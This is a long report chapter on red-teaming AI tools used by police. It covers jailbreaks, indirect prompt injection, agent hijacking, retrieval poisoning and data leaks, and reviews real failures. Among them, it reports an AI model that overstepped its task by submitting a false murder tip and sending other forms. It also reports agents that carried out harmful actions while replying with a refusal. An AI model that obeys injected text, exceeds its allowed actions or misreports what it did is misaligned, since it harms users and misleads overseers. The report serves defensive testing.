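CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* praises this attention to process and rigour. One drawback was that the organisers also began to require submissions in English, because the judges struggled to grade Japanese and Korean. That rule excluded the kind of failure that the Singapore challenge recruited testers in nine languages to find. A British police force would face the same problem with translated phone audio, because it can test only the languages it has people to check.

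Another reply is that crowds of testers are useful for finding many different kinds of failure. Kennedy and colleagues describe the main aim of red teaming as coverage, meaning a view of all the ways a system can do harm. A long, varied list of failures serves that aim even if it doesn't show how often each failure occurs. This is fair as long as nobody treats the length of the list as a measure of danger.

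Duplicates can even be useful, because the overlap between two groups of testers gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose security testers find 12 distinct weaknesses in a chatbot, call handlers working separately find 10, and 4 are on both lists. The call handlers found a third of the weaknesses that the security testers knew about. If they found a third of all the weaknesses there are, the total is

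12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

The two groups have found 18 weaknesses between them, so about 12 remain. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the two groups search independently. It will be too low if both groups mostly find the obvious weaknesses, and too high if each looks for things that the other ignores, as the argument for mixed teams predicts. Even a rough estimate would help a force decide whether to pay for another week of testing, but the organisers must record who reported each weakness before they remove duplicates.

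## Controlled experiments on prompt injection and other attacks

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the model, the attacker's access and the definition of success beforehand, then count successes among a known number of attempts. The attacks are less varied than in a public exercise, where many people can attack a system however they like.

Most of the experiments below targeted commercial models in simulated offices, banks or shops, and none attacked a police tool. To do similar damage in a police force, an attacker would need a way to reach the tool, and the tool's permissions, filters or human checks might stop an attack that worked in the laboratory.

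### Jailbreaks, in one message or many

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it many examples of requests it should turn down. A direct jailbreak asks for the forbidden content in a form so unlike those examples that the model doesn't refuse.

An attacker can also apply gradual pressure over many messages. The model computes each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so each small concession makes the next one more likely.

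VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations of several messages. Promptfoo has a commercial interest in striking results, and GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports in its safety overview of Astra that the improvement extends to longer exchanges. These are OpenAI's own results, and they cover one kind of forbidden content.

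That limits how much a police force can learn from them. Attackers can reach a police chatbot, since anyone can type into a public chat box. But developers work hard to train models to refuse requests for cyberattacks, and that training doesn't target a police chatbot's worst replies, such as a wrong deadline or a failure to mention 999, because they look harmless. A model could refuse every request in OpenAI's set and still agree that a deadline is next month after a user wrongly insists on it for 20 messages.

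A narrow chatbot has protections that a general model lacks, including checks on each question and human operators who can take over. But it can't cut off everyone who writes at length, because frightened people do that too.

### Instructions hidden in documents

An indirect injection succeeds if hostile text reaches the model and the model treats it as part of its task. The attacker never interacts with the tool directly, and Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attack may work without any direct input from the user.

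The largest comparison of direct and indirect attacks comes from a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping assistant. Participants saw each response immediately and could revise their attack. An attack succeeded if the agent broke a specific rule, such as one against revealing private data. Automated graders judged attacks first, and experts from the British and American AI safety institutes heard appeals.

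Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. A session could contain several attempts. The 1.8 million attempts produced about 62,000 violations, a rate of 3.4% per attempt.

Gray Swan then ran a competition on indirect injection alone, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 3.2% is a rate per attempt, so it can't be compared directly with the 27.1% for indirect attacks in the spring, which is per session.

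The second competition also defined success more strictly. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a reply that did not reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attack hidden in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks normal to the user.

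If a suspect had planted an instruction in one message, an officer who asks for a summary of the suspect's messages could receive one that leaves out a threatening message.

Some attacks partly succeed. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of indirect attacks on an agent system from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Two graders agreed closely on how often the attacks fully succeeded (5.6% and 5.3%), but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. Partial compliance matters more for a case summary than for an all-or-nothing action such as a bank transfer, because a summary that follows half of a hidden instruction may still favour the attacker.

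One of the graders found that the agent had explicitly refused in 68.4% of the runs. For a police force, an explicit refusal could be the most useful outcome, because the officer learns from it that somebody has put hostile text in the file. A summariser that ignored the instruction without reporting it would produce a good summary but leave the officer unaware of the tampering.

Several differences limit how far these results apply to real case files. A suspect would not know the tool's standing instructions or what the officer will ask. Transcription may garble a spoken attack, and software may remove text hidden from human readers. A summariser without other tools can't send or delete anything, so the harm is limited to the summary unless someone acts on it.

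### Turning an agent's tools against its user

When an agent reads hostile text, the attacker can try to make it use any of its tools. The software carries out the action with the permissions of the agent or the logged-in officer, so the attacker needs no password.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether hostile text could hijack an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters hostile text while doing an ordinary task. The testers counted a hijacking as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task.

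The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers from Britain's AISI to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, though a buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have thought the agent fairly safe.

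The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated workplaces, which were for banking, travel booking and a messaging service, even though the team had not designed the attacks for those settings. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the tool.

CAISI also tested the effect of repeating attacks. It used five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting a user's files for ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts.

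If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate was 80%, so all 25 attempts failed in about a fifth of cases, which means some combinations of task and attack were far harder than others. The average also combines attacks that differ in harm. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious program often succeeded. Bulk data theft rarely did, but it would do far more damage than a stray email.

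*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in more than 50 simulated programs, including copies of Gmail and Slack. An automated attacker developed the attacks against a stand-in agent, and people then reviewed them. Software judged whether each attack had succeeded by checking the simulated program afterwards, for example to see whether money had moved. Agents that used Google's development kit did worst against indirect attacks, which succeeded against them 55.7% of the time. Attacks on the most resistant agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded about 25% of the time.

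These rates are high partly because in some tests the attacker could alter the descriptions of the agent's tools, or the packaged instructions (known as skills) that an agent loads for a particular job. These attacks worked better than planting text in emails and files. A suspect can reach only the emails and files, but a compromised supplier could reach the tool descriptions and skills.

Chen and colleagues also found that some agents carried out the harmful action and then refused the request in their reply. A tester who read only the reply would wrongly conclude that the defence had worked.

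Differences in permissions are the main reason these results may not apply to police and government tools. An agent that can only sort calls has no files to steal, even if an attacker controls it completely. An agent with an officer's email account and access to records would be much more like the agents tested, and Chen and colleagues found that email, calendars and messaging were among the easiest settings to attack.

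### Planted text in a retrieval store

A RAG tool answers from the passages its search finds, so an attacker who adds a passage to the store can change the answers. The passage must be similar enough to the expected question for the search to select it, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

Planted text can do harm without containing an instruction. A page that gives the wrong phone number for victim support could be enough, and a filter that looks for commands would not block it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that planted text can persist across queries and sessions.

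The best-known demonstration is PoisonedRAG, from 2024, which used planted passages to make a model give a chosen answer to a chosen question. Since then, much of the research has been on defences. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues looked for properties that distinguish hostile passages from ordinary ones and used them to filter passages. They report performance close to that of the original system.

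*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an even better result for a design that keeps private material separate from public content. In the designers' tests, no poisoning attack succeeded on any of four collections. One collection was the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, which resemble what a fraud investigator might have to search.

An attack success rate of zero in the designers' own tests should be treated with caution, because defences that pass fixed tests often fail against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. Separation may hold up better than filtering, because it does not depend on recognising hostile text. But it can't help if the hostile text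 is in something that legitimately belongs to the private material, such as a suspect's messages.

More recent tests make conditions harder for both attackers and defenders. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) uses the full sets of Wikipedia passages behind two standard question collections, with about 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages. In its most restrictive setting, the attacker cannot see the search rankings or scores. The study compares eight defences with an undefended system and counts the planted passages that reach the top search results before any defence acts.

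The number of pages a tool searches affects how well such results transfer to it. Ask Marlshire searches only 340 pages, so a planted passage would be easier for the search to select because there are few others to choose from. But a member of staff could read all 340 pages for planted text in a week or two, which nobody could do with Wikipedia.

An outsider would find it hardest to plant a passage in GOV.UK Chat's store, easier in Marlshire's nightly copy of partner pages, and easiest in a case file. Recording who supplied each passage, and showing that to the officer, would at least make it harder to mistake a suspect's claim for a police finding.

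### Leaks of instructions and personal data

A tool's standing instructions are part of the same input as the user's question, so the model can reproduce them in its answer. Telling the model to keep them secret only adds another instruction, which it may not follow. Other people's data can leak in this way only if the software puts it into the model's input or gives the model a tool to fetch it.

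In the spring 2025 competition, direct attacks on confidentiality succeeded 7.8% of the time and indirect ones 29.8%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a single rate for all leaks of sensitive or private information, so these figures don't show how often hidden instructions leaked. In one successful attack, a user persuaded a medical AI assistant to open another patient's records, against its rules. The assistant had a tool that could fetch any patient's records, with no safeguard other than the model's judgment.

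The same attack would threaten a police chatbot such as Bobbi if it had access to case records. But if the software fetches only records the verified user may see, persuading the model gives an attacker no additional records. The competition's results would then apply poorly to the chatbot, and attackers would target the identity check instead.

Membership inference can leak information without revealing any text from the store. The attacker asks questions to work out whether the store contains a particular record. A suspect who learned that a police store held a statement about him would know that someone had reported him, which is what the suspect in Marlshire's threat model wants to find out. A test that searched replies for the victim's name or address would miss this leak.

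*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also reports that membership inference failed against its design, as did attempts to extract the private text through prompt injection and to reconstruct it from the encrypted lists of numbers that the search uses. Like its poisoning results, these come from the designers' own tests.

### Whether newer models resist better

Success rates have fallen sharply for some models, at least against attacks that testers collected earlier and replayed. In the system card (safety report) it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic says it no longer reports results on the attacks from the spring 2025 competition because its models had resisted all or nearly all of them for several releases.

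Anthropic now tests models with 1,130 attacks from a later competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. For the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the chance ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%. Anthropic chose the benchmark and ran the comparisons itself, though it tested its own models without extra safeguards. Still, given a tenfold difference, a police force should ask which model a product uses before it asks about the filters.

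Anthropic also ran tests with repeated attempts and stronger attackers, because replayed attacks can't show what happens when the attacker revises them. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked when the models could reason before answering.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no extra safeguards | Opus 5, no extra safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
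|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The improvement is real but uneven. In the coding test, only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The automated attacker had also been trained on earlier models, and one trained on Opus 5 might have done better. In the browsing test, no attack succeeded when the model was used with software that inspects incoming text and separately blocks dangerous actions. By the 3/n rule, up to about 2% of similar scenarios could still have a weakness.

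A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Without extra safeguards, 0.45% of the coding attacks and 29.7% of the browsing attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, another recent Anthropic model. None of these tests used witness statements, and it is risky to guess which result a police summariser would resemble.

Google DeepMind produced the strongest evidence that the problem remains. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used a group of AI agents to attack other models, making up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. An attack counted as successful if the target model used a tool unrelated to the user's task in exactly the way the attacker had chosen. For instance, a model helping a user book a tutor might log blood pressure readings.

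The most resistant target was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Weaker Gemini models failed against it in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. A tester who had stopped early, or used last year's model as the attacker, would have reported much better security. Attackers will also get better models, so an unchanged tool that passes this year may fail the same kind of test next year.

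Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each resisted in only 1 of the 100 scenarios. A police force that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep sensitive files away from an outside company, but the tool may be much easier to manipulate through the contents of those files.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences outside the Gemini models and chose harmless actions so that a model could not block an attack by recognising danger. Both choices probably raise the success rates above what an attacker would achieve against a finished product. In a smaller test with the outside defences on, a less capable attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 attempts at each. That test used different tasks, so the defences can't account for all of the difference.

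Attack success rates have fallen against old attacks, against many human attackers and in Anthropic's own adaptive tests, but they remain high when a very capable model attacks with a large budget. Gray Swan held six rounds of its competition between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a supplier's result from the first round is already old.

### From the laboratory to a case file

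Laboratory attackers usually have advantages that a suspect lacks. In the second Gray Swan competition, attackers could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues describe the competition's attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. Anthropic makes a similar point about its adaptive tests, noting that real attackers don't know the details of the system and risk detection with each attempt.

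Attackers' lack of feedback is probably the greatest protection for a case-file tool. Someone who plants text in his own phone messages may never see the tool's summary. He can't tell whether the attack failed because of its wording, because the search skipped the message, or because the police never seized the phone.

If the police tool uses a general commercial model, as Calder and colleagues expect, an attacker can buy access to the same model and practise on an invented case file. Practising on a different model can also work, especially if that model is harder to attack. In a large red-teaming competition, attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests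 that the attacks that transfer may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. Keeping the supplier's name secret would therefore provide only limited protection.

A case file may also give an attacker repeated attempts from one planted message. If the tool writes a new summary each time an officer adds a document, the message gets another chance to work. The attacker does not have to send anything more, so a limit on suspicious messages from one account would not help.

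Public bodies may also be slow to adopt better models. GOV.UK Chat was using Claude Sonnet 4 in October 2025, although Anthropic had already released a newer Sonnet. Replacing a model means repeating accuracy tests and approvals, so a police tool could easily use a model a year older than those in the latest system cards, and the relevant rate is the one for the model it uses.

These experiments test human review less than any other safeguard. The second competition required attackers to hide what they had done, but it scored the agent's final reply against written criteria and did not show the reply to real users. An officer who reads only the summary would see no sign that a message was missing. An officer who also reads the original messages might notice the omission, but the tool would then save less time.

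Most of these experiments counted an attack as successful when it caused an event that software can verify, such as a sent email or an exact tool call. For police, the harm to worry about may be a change of emphasis, in which a summary gives the suspect's account first and calls the victim's account disputed. This might be easier to achieve than a bank transfer, because the model does not have to do anything that looks dangerous. The laboratory success rates leave out such attacks, so they could be too low for a case-file summariser, even though the attackers in the experiments were unusually well informed.

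## Failures found in tools already in use

The public failures of police and city tools described below had ordinary causes, such as a television left on or a search result that nobody checked. Laboratory experiments on prompt injection, by contrast, begin with an attacker.

### A film in the background

In late 2025, the police department in Heber City, Utah, was trying out two products that draft reports from body-camera recordings. One draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, though nobody had tried to make the software fail. In FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant explained that the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing nearby, and the software had worked it into the report.

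The frog report may have come from another force, however. According to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Heber City's police chief told the city council a similar story in late October. In his version, the report came from West Jordan, where his son-in-law is an officer, and the television was showing "Harry Potter". Heber City's own trial began in early November, so the chief can't have been describing one of its drafts. Either both forces had such a report, or one story changed as people retold it.

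It is also unclear which product produced the frog. FOX 13 News mentions both tools on trial, Axon's Draft One and a start-up's Code Four, but doesn't link the frog to either. WDBO, a Florida radio station, quoted the same sergeant and named Draft One. KSL's *AI revolution* reported that West Jordan was also testing Draft One. A force choosing between the two products shouldn't count the frog against either.

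In both versions of the story, a microphone recorded a television and the software reported fiction as fact. That mechanism is the part a red team needs. Fortune (2024) described an earlier example from Oklahoma City, in which a draft included another officer's remark about the colour of a getaway car. The sergeant didn't remember hearing the remark, but he judged the report completely accurate. However, an officer who never noticed a remark cannot check it from memory.

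A frog is also about the easiest error for an officer to spot. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have described someone shouting about a knife, which would look normal in a police report. Errors that reach a newspaper tend to be strange enough to notice and funny enough to repeat, so they are a poor guide to the errors still in case files.

To test for this, a red team could stage the same traffic stop several times with a loudspeaker nearby. In one run the loudspeaker would stay off, to show which errors occur anyway. In others it would play a cartoon, a crime drama, or a voice telling the software what to write (an indirect prompt injection). The testers would compare the transcript with the narrative each time to find out whether errors about who was speaking came from the speech recognition or the language model. The draft from one mock stop that FOX 13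 News watched in Heber City was fairly normal but still needed corrections, and a single run can't show much more than that.

Code Four works from video as well as audio, so its testers should also put misleading text in front of the camera, for instance on a phone screen.

The frog incident shows that speech from a bystander or a television can end up in a draft police report. A suspect could exploit this by deliberately saying things for the microphone to record, though the incident is not evidence that any suspect has done so.

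### How Draft One turns sound into a report

Draft One uses a language model from OpenAI to write the narrative from a transcript of the speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported in a July 2025 investigation that Draft One does not use the pictures. If an officer watches a man hide a bag, the draft will leave that out unless somebody mentions it aloud.

Stanley recounts that an Axon executive told prosecutors the company turns off "all the creativity" and adds a "law enforcement layer". The layer is a set of instructions on what a good report looks like and when to ask the officer for more detail. Turning off creativity presumably means making the model's choice of words less random. That should make the drafts more consistent, but a model can consistently make the same mistake, such as repeating a line from a film.

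Stanley also cites customers' complaints, collected by a trade publication, that the product does worse with long interviews, pursuits, loud places and radio chatter. These are obvious conditions to include in a test.

The draft has bracketed gaps for details such as a suspect's appearance, and the officer has to fill in or delete each one. The officer then signs a statement that he has reviewed the report and is willing to testify to its accuracy, and copies the text into the department's records system. Departments can reword the statement or turn it off.

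An officer who fills in a gap in the draft has reached that line but may not have checked the sentences around it. EFF also found that Axon had told one department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread reports. A red team should test these safeguards by trying to submit a draft without reading it.

Axon offers a stronger check, an optional setting that inserts absurd sentences, such as one mentioning a flying squirrel, which the officer has to remove. This amounts to a small red-team test of the officer with every report. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use it, according to Stanley. Heber City had the setting off, and its police chief told The Park Record he hadn't known about it.

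The Summit County Sheriff's Office, also in Utah, did turn the setting on, in a 90-day trial with six deputies. The deputies had to read each draft closely, which used up much of the time they were supposed to save, and the office decided not to buy the product. Six deputies are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that some of the large time savings departments report with the setting off may come from officers reading less. Heber City's chief said in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) that a report now takes about ten minutes instead of an hour. Stanley cites a randomised trial in another department, in which officers who used the software wrote their reports no faster than those who didn't.

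If a test uses absurd sentences, an officer can learn to look for those and skim everything else. Plausible errors, such as a changed car colour or a "no" turned into a "yes", would be a better test.

The test should also cover the kinds of incident for which the department actually uses the tool. In 2024, Draft One's default settings excluded arrests and felonies, but Axon executives said that most of the agencies then using it had removed the restriction and were drafting reports on every kind of incident.

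### The drafts that nobody kept

EFF asked police departments for public records to find out whether anyone could check Draft One's output afterwards. It found that the software did not keep a draft after the officer had copied the text and closed the window.

Axon did not dispute this. One of its product managers had told an audience that the design was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas Axon's software writes one version and the officer writes another.

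EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, so its emphasis is unsurprising, but its reply is persuasive. An officer revising a draft written by software may have no idea why it contains a particular claim, whereas he would know where the original wording came from if he had written it himself.

Axon's other defence is its audit trail, which it describes as unalterable. The trail records who used the tool, when, and with which evidence. The examples EFF obtained recorded requests for drafts, signatures and changes of settings, but nothing about the text of the reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to list the reports drafted with the tool. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because each one ended with a disclosure that staff could search for.

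If anyone had kept the drafts of those 3,000 reports, a researcher could have estimated an error rate by comparing a random sample of drafts with their recordings, then checking which errors the officers had corrected. The public evidence on drafting software consists of a few known errors, with no count of the drafts they came from, and thousands of reports in which the number of errors is unknown, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. A single confirmed incident can show that a failure is possible outside a laboratory, but not whether it happens once in ten drafts or once in a million.

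The missing drafts also make it harder to explain a particular error. Suppose a report says a suspect shouted that he had a knife, and the suspect denies it. An investigator would want to compare the report with two other records.

| What happened | The first draft | The recording |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented the remark | Contains it | Has no such words |
| The officer added it from memory, rightly or wrongly | Does not contain it | Has no such words |
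| The software picked up a television | Contains it | Has the words, spoken on television |
| Somebody set out to mislead the software | Contains it | Has the words in another voice, or an instruction to write them |

Without the software's draft, an investigator can't tell whether the model or the officer added a sentence that is in the report but not on the recording. When words in the report do match the recording, the investigator can't tell whether the software put them there or the officer heard them and typed them himself.

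Asking the officer may not help. Stanley warns that people's memories change to fit what they read later, so an officer who reads a false sentence in his own report may come to remember the event that way. Running the recording through the software again is also unreliable, because the output varies and the supplier may have updated the product since.

If the draft were kept, the records could show how the words got into the report, but not anyone's motive. A person who turns up a television to confuse the software leaves the same files as one who forgot to switch it off. Police would still have to find out the motive by asking people.

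California has since passed a law, SB 524, that requires police to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final version. It was still a bill when EFF published its findings, and EFF said that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law gives suppliers a strong commercial reason to build draft storage, and departments in other states could then ask for it too. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further and refused to accept any police narrative written with AI help.

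A first draft is still only part of the record. Without the transcript, an investigator may have to work out from the recording whether the speech recognition misheard a word or the language model misused it. To check whether a department keeps enough records, a red team can give an investigator only the records the department normally stores after an exercise, and ask which planted errors came from the model, which from an officer's edits and which from an attack. If the investigator can't tell, the team should report that as a separate finding.

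### The match that never took place

Missing records also delayed the discovery of what had happened in the best-known British case. In November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting supporters. The local safety advisory group, which advises on risks at large events, had recommended giving them no tickets. West Midlands Police then told the group in a written report that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

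The chief inspector of constabulary examined the report for the Home Secretary. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) traced the false match to a search the force had made with Microsoft's Copilot. He was told this by an interviewee, who called it "an AI hallucination".

Cooke's dates weaken the popular account that an AI error got the fans banned. The advisory group made its recommendation on 16 October 2025. The report with the false match was for an additional meeting on 24 October, which followed public criticism of that recommendation. The National (2026) wrote that the error partly led to the ban, but these dates don't support that claim.

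The error still mattered because the group's chair intended to treat the report as the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Cooke also thought that the commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

The match was one of eight inaccuracies Cooke listed. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police told his inspectors it was 1,200. It also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, and he was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that the force had exaggerated the fans' part in the disorder, and he blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

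Copilot may have contributed to more than one of the errors. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that a committee of MPs saw confidential evidence linking the tool to other inaccurate claims. The same document may therefore mix false claims generated by the software with officers' exaggerations, which could also happen in a police report with no surviving draft.

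It took months to establish that anyone had used AI. A newspaper questioned the report in November. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare it, and repeated this to MPs on 6 January 2026. Another interviewee contradicted him. Guildford then apologised to the MPs in a letter, saying he had believed until a few days earlier that the mistake came from a Google search. The Home Secretary said she had no confidence in him, and he retired the same week, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*.

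The police complaints body, the IOPC, said in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford and four others. One of them is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has not yet made any findings.

A search assistant that reads the web can also pick up pages written to mislead it, and a person who wanted the fans banned, or admitted, would have had a reason to publish one. Nobody has suggested that an outsider planted the false match.

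A red team could start by asking the tool about matches, arrests and protests that never happened. Some of the questions should assume that the event took place, since a hurried analyst might phrase them that way. The team could then put false items into a practice briefing and follow them through the force. Cooke found that some of the real report's material never went through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Testing Copilot alone would not have shown that the report bypassed people in the force who could have checked it.

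Half of the planted errors should support what the commanders already think, and half should contradict it. If confirmation bias matters as much as Cooke believes, more of the errors that support the commanders' views will go uncaught. The comparison would also show whether to spend money on a better tool or on a more sceptical reader.

Guildford's mistaken denial also shows a problem with scope, because a red team that had asked him which AI tools went into intelligence reports would have left Copilot off its list. Coleman, a Chicago police veteran, warns in *Shadow AI risks in policing* that officers may be using public chatbots to draft reports or summarise interviews without telling anyone, but gives no figures. A force can get a better idea of how many officers do this by asking junior staff, with a promise not to punish honest answers, and by checking which AI services its computers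 connect to.

### Bad advice for honest questions

New York City's MyCity chatbot gave wrong answers about the law even when no one was trying to trick it. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. In March 2024, The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, asked it the kinds of questions an owner might ask. The chatbot replied that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city.

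The journalists tested the tool without using a jailbreak or planting any text. The city left the chatbot online. In January 2026, the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

The journalists found the errors because they knew the law and checked the answers against it. A landlord might have been pleased with a wrong answer and never complained, and the rejected tenant would never have seen the conversation. User complaints are therefore a weak way to find this kind of failure, because the person harmed is often not the user.

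A red team can list questions whose correct legal answer is clearly "no", and have testers ask them while posing as people hoping for a "yes". Marlshire could do the same with questions about recording a neighbour or keeping lost property. A lawyer should write the correct answers before anyone sees the chatbot's replies. The team should ask each question in several wordings, because a model may answer correctly when the question is phrased in formal legal terms but wrongly when it is phrased as a shopkeeper would ask it.

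### A false tip from a machine

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website that the Philadelphia police run for such tips. The model suggested that it might know something about the case. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

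The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Anthropic noticed this on 28 September and stopped the automated testing, according to FOX 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. The company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website, which the company did not name, when the model should have stopped before sending them.

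The model that misbehaved belonged to Anthropic, and the police website only received what it sent. This was neither an attack nor a failure of a police language model, but it does confirm that a public tip form can receive a machine-written story about a real crime without anyone choosing to lie about that crime. If a department used a model to summarise its tips, such a story could become part of that model's input.

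The spam filter worked this time, though neither report explains why. It may have flagged the message because of its writing, or only because of the connection it came from, and an attacker could change either. The police also did not know that a machine had written the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days after it arrived, and someone sending false tips on purpose would not have told them.

A red team could test how much protection the filter offers by sending invented tips to a copy of the site. The tips would include both machine-written and human-written ones, sent from different networks and accounts. If a model summarises the tips, a few should contain text addressed to the model. The team would count how many false tips get through and how many honest ones end up in the spam folder.

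The second count matters just as much on a site for murder tips. A frightened witness may write from an anonymous account or use a chatbot to improve the English, and a filter could treat either as a sign of spam. If the site received 400 honest tips a year and the filter wrongly rejected 5% of them, detectives would never read 20 of those tips.

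## Turning findings into fixes and reports

The worst finding from the exercise at Marlshire, the fictional police force, is that an altered page from the victims' charity made the chatbot give out a fraudster's phone number in 3 of 5 attempts. The force now has to find out how bad the weakness is, fix it and decide whom to tell.

### Confirming the finding and rating its severity

A tester who had no part in the original attack runs 50 new conversations from the log. She asks for support in ten wordings, five times each, and the chatbot gives out the planted number in 29 of 50 conversations (58%). When she repeats the test with the charity's original page, the chatbot never gives out that number.

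The retrieved passages help locate the fault. For two of the ten wordings, the search didn't find the altered page. It found the page in the other 40 conversations, and the model used the number in 29 of them. Making the page harder to find would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

Marlshire rates severity by the worst harm a successful attack could plausibly cause. It separately records the attack's success rate and the access an attacker needs.

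| Severity | Worst plausible harm | Time allowed for containment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Death or serious injury, or false material in evidence | Same day |
| High | Loss of money, private information or a legal right | Three days |
| Medium | An error that users can easily notice and put right | Two weeks |
| Low | Embarrassment or a little wasted time | Next planned release |

The College of Policing recommends similar reasoning for tools that classify or predict. A force should tolerate very few missed cases if a miss could put someone at risk of death, but it can accept more false alarms if each one only means that someone receives an unnecessary leaflet about burglary.

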